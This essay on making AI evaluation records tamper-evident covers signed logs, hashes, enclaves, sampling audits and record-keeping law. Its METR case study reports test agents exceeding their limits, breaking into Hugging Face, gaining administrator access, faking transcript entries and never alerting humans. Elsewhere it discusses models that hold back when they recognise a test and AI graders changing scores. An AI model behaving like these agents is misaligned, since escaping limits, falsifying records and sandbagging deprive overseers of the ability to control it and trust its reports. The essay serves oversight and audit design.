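The companies clearly know how to sign model output. Anthropic signs its models' reasoning so that its systems can later recognize text that Claude produced, and Google does something similar. Ansari found that no company in the survey let customers of its model services check that a model was running in an enclave, which Ansari attributed to product decisions rather than missing technology. But Ansari estimated that zero-knowledge proofs needed roughly five to ten years of research. The systems published two months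 later suggest that this estimate was too cautious, at least for tests that don't need immediate results.

Some newer tools have the same gap. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) introduces a common format for testing AI agents and acknowledges that anyone who handles its reports can edit them. Hashes and signatures are planned for a later version. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes a system in which graders commit to their scores before anything is revealed. In its pilot study, AI graders changed some of their scores after the reveal.

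Until results are signed, labels can at least show who reported them. Reuel and colleagues label a score "first-party only" if only the model's developer has reported it.

### One test with 500 runs

A developer could get much of the benefit with simple tools. Suppose it plans to give a model 100 hacking tasks, five times each, and has promised extra safeguards if the success rate reaches 25%. It could keep the evaluation record like this:

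1. Before the first run, the developer registers a plan with an outside witness. The plan lists the tasks, the settings, the grading rules, the number of runs and the reasons for which a run may be thrown out. If the tasks are secret, the developer registers a hash of them.
2. The developer hashes the model, including its standing instructions and filters, and adds the hash to the plan.
3. Software numbers the runs from 1 to 500. It adds an entry to a tamper-evident log when each run starts, and another when it ends with the score and a hash of the transcript.
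4. Every half hour, the software sends the witness a signed checkpoint, even if no run has finished.
5. The developer keeps every transcript.

The model being tested must not be able to write to the record.

Suppose the model succeeds in 130 runs, or 26%. Changing six successes to failures would lower the rate to 24.8%, and deleting seven successful runs would lower it to 24.9%, both below the threshold.

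| What goes wrong | What reveals it |
|---|---|
| Someone changes six scores after the test | The log no longer matches the witness's checkpoints |
| Someone deletes seven runs | Seven numbers are missing from the 500 in the plan |
| The developer releases a different model | The released model has a different hash |
| The developer hashes one model but tests a weaker one | An enclave or a proof, but not the log |
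| The test stops after run 300 | The checkpoints stop, and 200 runs in the plan have no result |
| The grader marks successes as failures | Re-scoring the transcripts |
| The developer tries several versions privately and registers the one with the lowest score | Nothing in the record |
| The tasks are a poor measure of hacking ability | Nothing in the record |

On its own, the hash of the model shows only that the developer had a certain file. To prove that this file produced the answers, the developer would need an enclave or a zero-knowledge proof. The hash still helps guard against accidental mix-ups, and it stops the developer from later claiming to have tested a different version. Outsiders can compare it with the released model only if they can download that model or the developer runs it in an enclave.

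As in the 1988 example, missing checkpoints show when the test stopped but not why. Readers could narrow down the cause by checking the log to see whether run 301 had started. If the developer starts over, it has to register a new plan, and readers can see that an earlier attempt was left unfinished. They can then ask for the first 300 transcripts.

Private tests are the biggest gap. A developer could run all 500 attempts on ten versions of a model before registering anything, much as Meta privately tested 27 versions on LMArena, and the official record would still be perfect. An employee might reveal this. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews, which need no special hardware, to be effective ways of verifying claims about AI development.

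### Re-scoring a random sample

The log preserves any wrong scores along with the right ones, so somebody has to read the transcripts to check them. Reading all 500 may take too long, but a random sample can catch widespread errors.

If 5% of the scores are wrong, the chance that 59 randomly chosen transcripts were all scored correctly is about 0.95^59, or 4.8%. A checker who re-scores 59 transcripts therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If there are only 500 transcripts in total, the chance rises to 96%.

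The developer must not be able to predict the sample. The checker should choose it after the witness has received the final checkpoint, for example by using lottery numbers drawn the next day. Each sampled transcript must then match its hash in the log. If the developer says it has lost a transcript, the checker should count it as an error, because otherwise the developer could hide embarrassing transcripts by claiming to have lost them.

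A sample of 59 may still be too small. In the example, six wrong scores out of 500, or 1.2%, were enough to bring the result below 25%. A sample of 59 would include at least one of them only 53% of the time. For a 95% chance, the checker would have to re-score 196 transcripts. As in an election audit, a close result needs a larger sample.

For the same reason, checking a fixed percentage of results can be misleading. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that independent evaluators re-run 2% of the results that organizations submit. If 25 of 500 submissions were wrong, a random 2% sample would contain ten submissions and have only a 40% chance of including a wrong one. The proposal partly compensates by selecting more submissions with scores close to a limit.

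### Cost and secrecy

Developers may object that all this takes too many resources. The log needs only 32 kilobytes to store 1,000 hashes of 32 bytes each. Attestations and proofs require more computation. If each of the 500 runs uses 20,000 tokens, the whole test uses 10 million. The speeds below come from different models and machines, so the comparison is only rough.

| Method | Time on one machine |
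|---|---|
| GPU without protection | 14 hours |
| GPU with protection, 7% slower | 15 hours |
| Enclave in *Attestable Audits* | 63 days |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of all 500 runs | 2 to 104 days, after the test |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of 59 random runs | 7 hours to 12 days, after the test |

With protected GPUs, computing time is no longer a good reason to refuse. Trask and colleagues found that the main difficulty was the human work of negotiating legal agreements and reviewing code. A developer that releases a new model every few weeks might reasonably worry about repeating this work, although it could reuse the agreements and most of the code.

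Secrecy is a more serious objection. Transcripts from a biological weapons test could help someone build such a weapon, and any transcript may reveal how a model works. The developer can publish hashes instead of the text, as long as it mixes a random number into each hash so that short answers can't easily be guessed. Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs can hide the model and the questions too. But someone still has to see the transcripts to re-score them, so a developer would have to trust a few outsiders, as Google did with AVERI.

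### Broken hardware and models that hide their abilities

Schnabl and colleagues cite published attacks on enclaves that read secrets through side effects of the chip's work, interrupt the chip at chosen moments, or give it false information about where data is in memory. Someone who extracted a chip's signing key could forge attestations for tests that never happened. Running the same test on chips from several manufacturers would make forgery harder, but a flaw in any one of the chips could leak the model.

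How much this matters depends on who might cheat. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips could withstand a well-resourced government. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a sealed case with a second processor that would verify claims about how the chip is used. If anyone tampered with the case, a separate mechanism would erase the secrets on both chips, including the key for signing those claims. But nobody has yet built a version secure enough for treaties between rival states. A company is a weaker opponent than a government, though it may have its own chips and plenty of time to tamper with them unobserved. The 500-run record gives some protection even if the hardware fails, because a forger would also have to produce transcripts that matched the witness's checkpoints.

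None of these methods solves the problem of a model that behaves differently during testing. The hash will reveal whether a developer swapped in a safer model for the test, but if the same model recognizes the test and holds back, the hash will match and every signature will be valid. Petrie and colleagues describe making evaluations work against models trained to underperform as a very difficult open problem. Their hardware might be able to show that no such training took place, but they think this would be hard to do without exposing the developer's secrets.

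Attestations for individual answers could help a little. If a model passed its safety test and later gave a user instructions for a weapon, the scheme in *Attestable Audits* would give that user signed evidence that the tested model had written them, which the user could take to a regulator.

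## Outside access to evaluation records: assessors and the law

A regulator who received signed evidence of a dangerous answer would still need the developer's own records to find out how the model passed its tests. So far, outsiders have mostly seen such records by invitation. One of the fullest examples followed an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing went beyond the test's limits and broke into Hugging Face.

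METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organization, to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found and estimates how much of the record they had.

### The records METR received

OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions and a period from 26 June to 13 July. They left out the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether it was part of a wider pattern. METR could not search OpenAI's systems itself and had to ask for data, which OpenAI then selected.

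OpenAI handed over a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left for one another. It also handed over transcripts showing what individual agents did and how they reasoned, and this set grew over three visits.

| | 29–31 July | 5–6 August | 15–16 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts available | About 80, later 285 | About 285 | About 1,300 |
| How OpenAI chose them | Mainly by searching for signs of the break-in | The same set | By adding every transcript that matched a simple search for use of the message board |
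| Estimated share of the relevant activity | Unknown | About 30% | Just over 90% |

METR estimated these shares by checking one record against the other. During the second visit, it picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and METR found the transcripts for only three of those. With so few messages, the true share could have been anywhere from about 7% to 45%. OpenAI repeated the test with around 300 messages about the attack and got the figure of roughly 30%.

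On the third visit, METR traced 93 of 100 messages (95% confidence interval about 86% to 97%) to the exact action that had produced them, and another six to an agent in the set. It concluded that it had transcripts from nearly all the agents involved, but that many of the transcripts were incomplete.

The additional transcripts also let METR correct mistakes. METR had thought that "PHASEONE" in the messages meant a stage of a project, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name. On that visit it also learned that some agents had faked entries in their own transcripts. METR had warned OpenAI after the first visit that the data did not allow confident conclusions.

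This kind of check works because separate systems produced the two records. A message from an agent with no transcript shows that a transcript is missing, just as a list of polling stations shows when a tally sheet is missing. But both records came from OpenAI, and if the company had removed an agent's messages along with its transcript, the comparison would not have revealed the removal. METR reports no sign of this, and OpenAI's decision to supply a thousand more transcripts after a poor result makes it less likely. If an outside witness had held hashes of both records from the start, METR would not have had to rely on OpenAI's good faith.

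### What was missing

On 6 July, while fixing a security problem, OpenAI replaced the system that held the agents' earlier messages, which erased them. METR saw one transcript from before that date. OpenAI assured METR that it was not missing any critical steps from the rest of the period between 26 June and 6 July.

The later messages may also be incomplete. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the computers that held them, and OpenAI didn't copy the messages until 20 July. METR thought it unlikely that agents had changed or deleted much, but couldn't rule it out.

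The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the time of each action within the limits on time and computing power, so METR estimated the times and checked its estimates against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. A log that recorded the time of every action would have made the estimates unnecessary.

METR estimated that more than 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, in which the recorded result of a command was not real. The fakes it found were small experiments and easy to spot. Agents also tried to edit their transcripts afterwards, apparently without success. A tamper-evident log would have preserved the fakes, so the developer also has to record each command and its result somewhere the model cannot reach.

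About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal OpenAI model that METR could not test. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and blocked access to it, including for its own researchers. Most of the other agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR also used Sol to read the transcripts, because many transcripts were millions of tokens long. Sol made mistakes that METR took some time to notice, and it often accepted the agents' own view of what they were doing. METR could not rule out that Sol had lied.

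METR could still establish that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed an interest in how the test was scored. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases of agents considering whether to alert a human, and none of those agents did so. The exact numbers depend on the AI's classifications, but the overall account doesn't seem like one OpenAI would have written to protect itself.

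Hugging Face also had its own evidence, a forensic analysis that counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI could not have edited that record, but the record covered only what happened on Hugging Face's side.

### Who decided what METR could publish

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the terms. METR's private version quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 direct quotations, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR said the report noted any other removal that was important to its conclusions.

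METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledged considering whether a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. It said this had affected some drafting and editing decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

Commenters on the LessWrong copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, thought the team was too small and the scope too narrow. One wrote that nobody should call the report independent, since OpenAI could edit it and refuse to invite METR back. That commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, by law if necessary. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice let METR return for more data.

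The critics are right about the terms, but a report that measures how much evidence it lacks is much more useful than an ordinary company statement. METR had asked for more in a proposal for such investigations. According to The Decoder, it wanted investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. At OpenAI, METR interviewed nine researchers and eventually received most of the relevant transcripts, but it did not get the main model or its training data.

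### What other assessors see

Outside assessors described in system cards have often had access to the model but not to the developer's records. For example, the UK AI Security Institute attacked Fable 5's safeguards. Such tests produce new evidence, but they cannot show whether the developer reported its own tests correctly.

METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 went a little further. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) explains that an AI review of the model's reasoning helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. However, these answers were OpenAI's description of its own work.

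The evaluation took place under a confidentiality agreement, and METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published report. Sato, a METR researcher, wrote on LessWrong that the public version left out details of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. Sato said none of these omissions affected the conclusions.

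In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and review non-public evidence for its Frontier Risk Report. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company could then approve which non-public evidence METR published. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says this deeper access let METR state a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed. METR also prefers to assess a whole company at regular intervals instead of one model at release. That would help with models like GPT-6.1 Astra, which a company may test and never release.

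In all three METR projects, the companies decided whether to take part and could limit what METR published. None of them had to give METR a permanent copy of the evidence.

### Record-keeping duties in Europe, California and New York

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on models that pose a "systemic risk". As Ansari notes, the Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 calculations pose such a risk. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply.

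California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main disclosure rules are in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. New York copied much of this language into the final version of its law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The rows below describe the duties of large developers, which New York defines as those with annual revenue above $500 million.

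| | EU AI Act and Code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they must record | Evaluation methods and results; under the Code, also how they ran and scored each test | Summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk and their results | The same |
| How long they must keep it | At least ten years after the model goes on the market, under the Code | Five years, but only for information redacted from published documents | The same |
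| Who can see it | The EU's AI Office, on request | The public sees the summaries; the Office of Emergency Services gets separate ones about internal use | The public sees the summaries; an office in the Department of Financial Services gets those about internal use |
| Penalty for false information | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
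| Hashes or a full outside copy of test records | Not required | Not required | Not required |

The American retention rule covers only the information a developer redacts from what it publishes. If a developer runs 500 hacking tests, publishes a summary with a success rate of 26%, and blacks out the name of one tool, it must keep that name for five years. The rule doesn't stop it from deleting all 500 transcripts the next day.

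The two state laws also cover only certain dangers. *California SB 53* (2025), in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in specified ways, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. These duties would generally not cover Anthropic's tests of conversations about suicide.

Both states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The exception protects a developer that publishes an honest mistake, but it also means that a prosecutor might need transcripts to show that a company knew its figure was wrong, and the company was free to delete them. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $500 million.

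Neither law gives officials a specific right to inspect evaluation records, although an attorney general can seek documents in an investigation or lawsuit. Incident reports don't have to include these records either. New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but the report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use.

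### The stronger rules that lawmakers dropped

New York first passed a much more demanding law. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) required large developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the testing procedure, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. Penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

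Governor Kathy Hochul signed that bill on 19 December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Hochul had complained that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the amendments as a way to align the law with California's.

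Hochul had a point, since developers could reasonably disagree about how much detail an outsider needs to repeat a test. The legislature repealed the duty, but it could instead have listed the settings and files developers had to keep.

Even the original law would not have made test records tamper-evident. Developers would have kept the only copy, and the state's explicit right of access covered their safety protocols but not their test results.

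California's legislature also considered stronger rules. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) examined an August 2025 draft that would have made developers keep auditors' reports for five years. The final law has no audit requirement. The California State Assembly lists other changes to the bill, including a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and the removal of a requirement to publish risk assessments of models for internal use. Developers must instead send confidential summaries to the state.

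California protects some employees who report problems. As *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains, they can go to the attorney general or a federal authority if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or poses a serious danger to the public. These protections could help bring unreported test runs to light. However, legislators removed contractors from them. New York's final law has neither whistleblower protections nor outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

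New York could still strengthen its rules without passing another law. The new office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements if they would improve safety and transparency. For example, it might ask developers to publish a hash of their evaluation records with each system card. A developer might challenge this in court, but the law's wording seems broad enough to make it worth trying.

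### Europe's access to test results

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to document their evaluations and give the documentation to the AI Office on request. The Commission can also demand further information, appoint independent experts and run its own tests on a model. It can fine a company for negligently giving an incomplete answer, without having to prove a deliberate lie.

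Developers that sign the Code's safety chapter also send the AI Office a report when they put a model on the market. The report includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office therefore has its own copy of the report and of a small part of the evidence, and it can ask for more samples.

Five samples can help a reader understand a test, but they aren't enough to audit it. If six of 500 transcripts had the wrong score, a random set of five would have only about a 6% chance of including one. The developer also chooses the samples. A stricter rule would let the AI Office choose them after the developer had committed to hashes of all 500 transcripts.

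It is less clear what Europe can demand when a company tests a model it never sells. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Ansari cites legal research concluding that the Act, with only narrow exceptions, covers AI systems used inside a company, but adds that nobody has worked out the duties in detail. This uncertainty matters because OpenAI had not intended to release the main model in the Hugging Face incident.

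### Enforcement in December 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped from test environments and broke into other systems. The Next Web had reported in October that the Commission had asked the two companies how they contained and tested their models, and that some lawyers thought the research exemption put such testing beyond the Commission's reach. If the Commission opens the investigations, its requests for documents could show how much of an internal test it can see.

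California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Each side in an American lawsuit can normally demand relevant documents from the other, and a company that expects a lawsuit generally has to preserve them. The suit may therefore protect OpenAI's records from July better than SB 53's retention rule. But it can't restore the messages that OpenAI erased on 6 July, and a court may keep much of the evidence secret.

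### Should developers have to deposit their records?

Lawmakers could require developers to lodge evaluation records with an outside body while the tests are running. The best argument for this is that the outside body would have the records before anyone knew they were needed. According to The Decoder, at least a week passed between the agents' first troubling behaviour and OpenAI's discovery that its own models were responsible. METR did not reach an agreement with the company until 29 July. An inspector who arrives after the tests can examine only what remains, and nothing remained of Mexico's ballots after they were burned.

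The outside body would not necessarily have to read the records. The main options offer different protection.

| What the outside body holds | Can it reveal later changes? | Can it replace lost records? | Can outsiders read it without the developer's help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes only | Yes | No | No |
| An encrypted copy, with the developer holding the key | Yes | Yes, if the key survives | No |
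| An encrypted copy, with several outside bodies each holding part of the key | Yes | Yes | Yes, if enough of them agree |
| A readable copy | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Developers' first objection would probably be trade secrets. Transcripts can reveal how a company trains and runs its models, and OpenAI removed several details from METR's report for this reason. But OpenAI let three outsiders read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, so it evidently considered supervised access an acceptable risk. A permanent copy held by someone else is harder to control. Hashes would avoid almost all of this risk, and a split key would let a court or regulator open the files only after a serious incident.

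Hazardous material is a harder problem. A single archive of every developer's tests for biological weapons and hacking would be a very attractive target for spies and criminals. Encryption would help, but a theft could still do lasting damage if someone later obtained the key. For the most dangerous tests, it may be wiser to deposit only hashes and make the developer keep the transcripts in a secure place that inspectors can visit. Scher and Thiergart similarly suggest that, for international agreements, physical inspections can often substitute for technical checks that are not yet ready.

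Cost is a weaker objection to storing records than to reading them. If METR's 1,300 transcripts averaged five million tokens at four bytes each, they would take up 26 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Analysing them took about $400,000 worth of computing. A regulator could limit the cost by storing every record but reading only a random sample, or only the records of tests that led to an incident.

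Someone also has to run the archive. Ansari describes a proposal for cloud companies to act as record-keepers and verifiers, since they already operate the computers. They could record when a test ran and how much computing it used without relying on the developer's account. However, Google develops its own models, and Amazon and Microsoft have large investments in AI developers, so a cloud company might have as much reason as the developer to avoid a scandal.

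A non-profit like METR would have a different conflict of interest, because it needs developers to keep inviting it back. Mandatory access would reduce that pressure, and public funding would reduce it further. New York already plans to charge large developers to cover the cost of administering its law. A similar levy could pay for assessors the regulator chooses, so that a company could not punish an unwelcome report by withdrawing free computing or not inviting the assessor back.

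A deposit rule might also lead developers to run fewer exploratory tests, or to run them informally first, because embarrassing transcripts could end up in court. Legislators would have to decide which runs the rule covered. A rule that covered only the tests in a system card would miss private trial runs, while one that covered every experiment would fill the archive with irrelevant data. They could compromise by requiring deposits for all tests of specified dangerous abilities, including tests on models for internal use. Computing records could then help an inspector look for unregistered runs, though a small test might be hard to distinguish from ordinary research.
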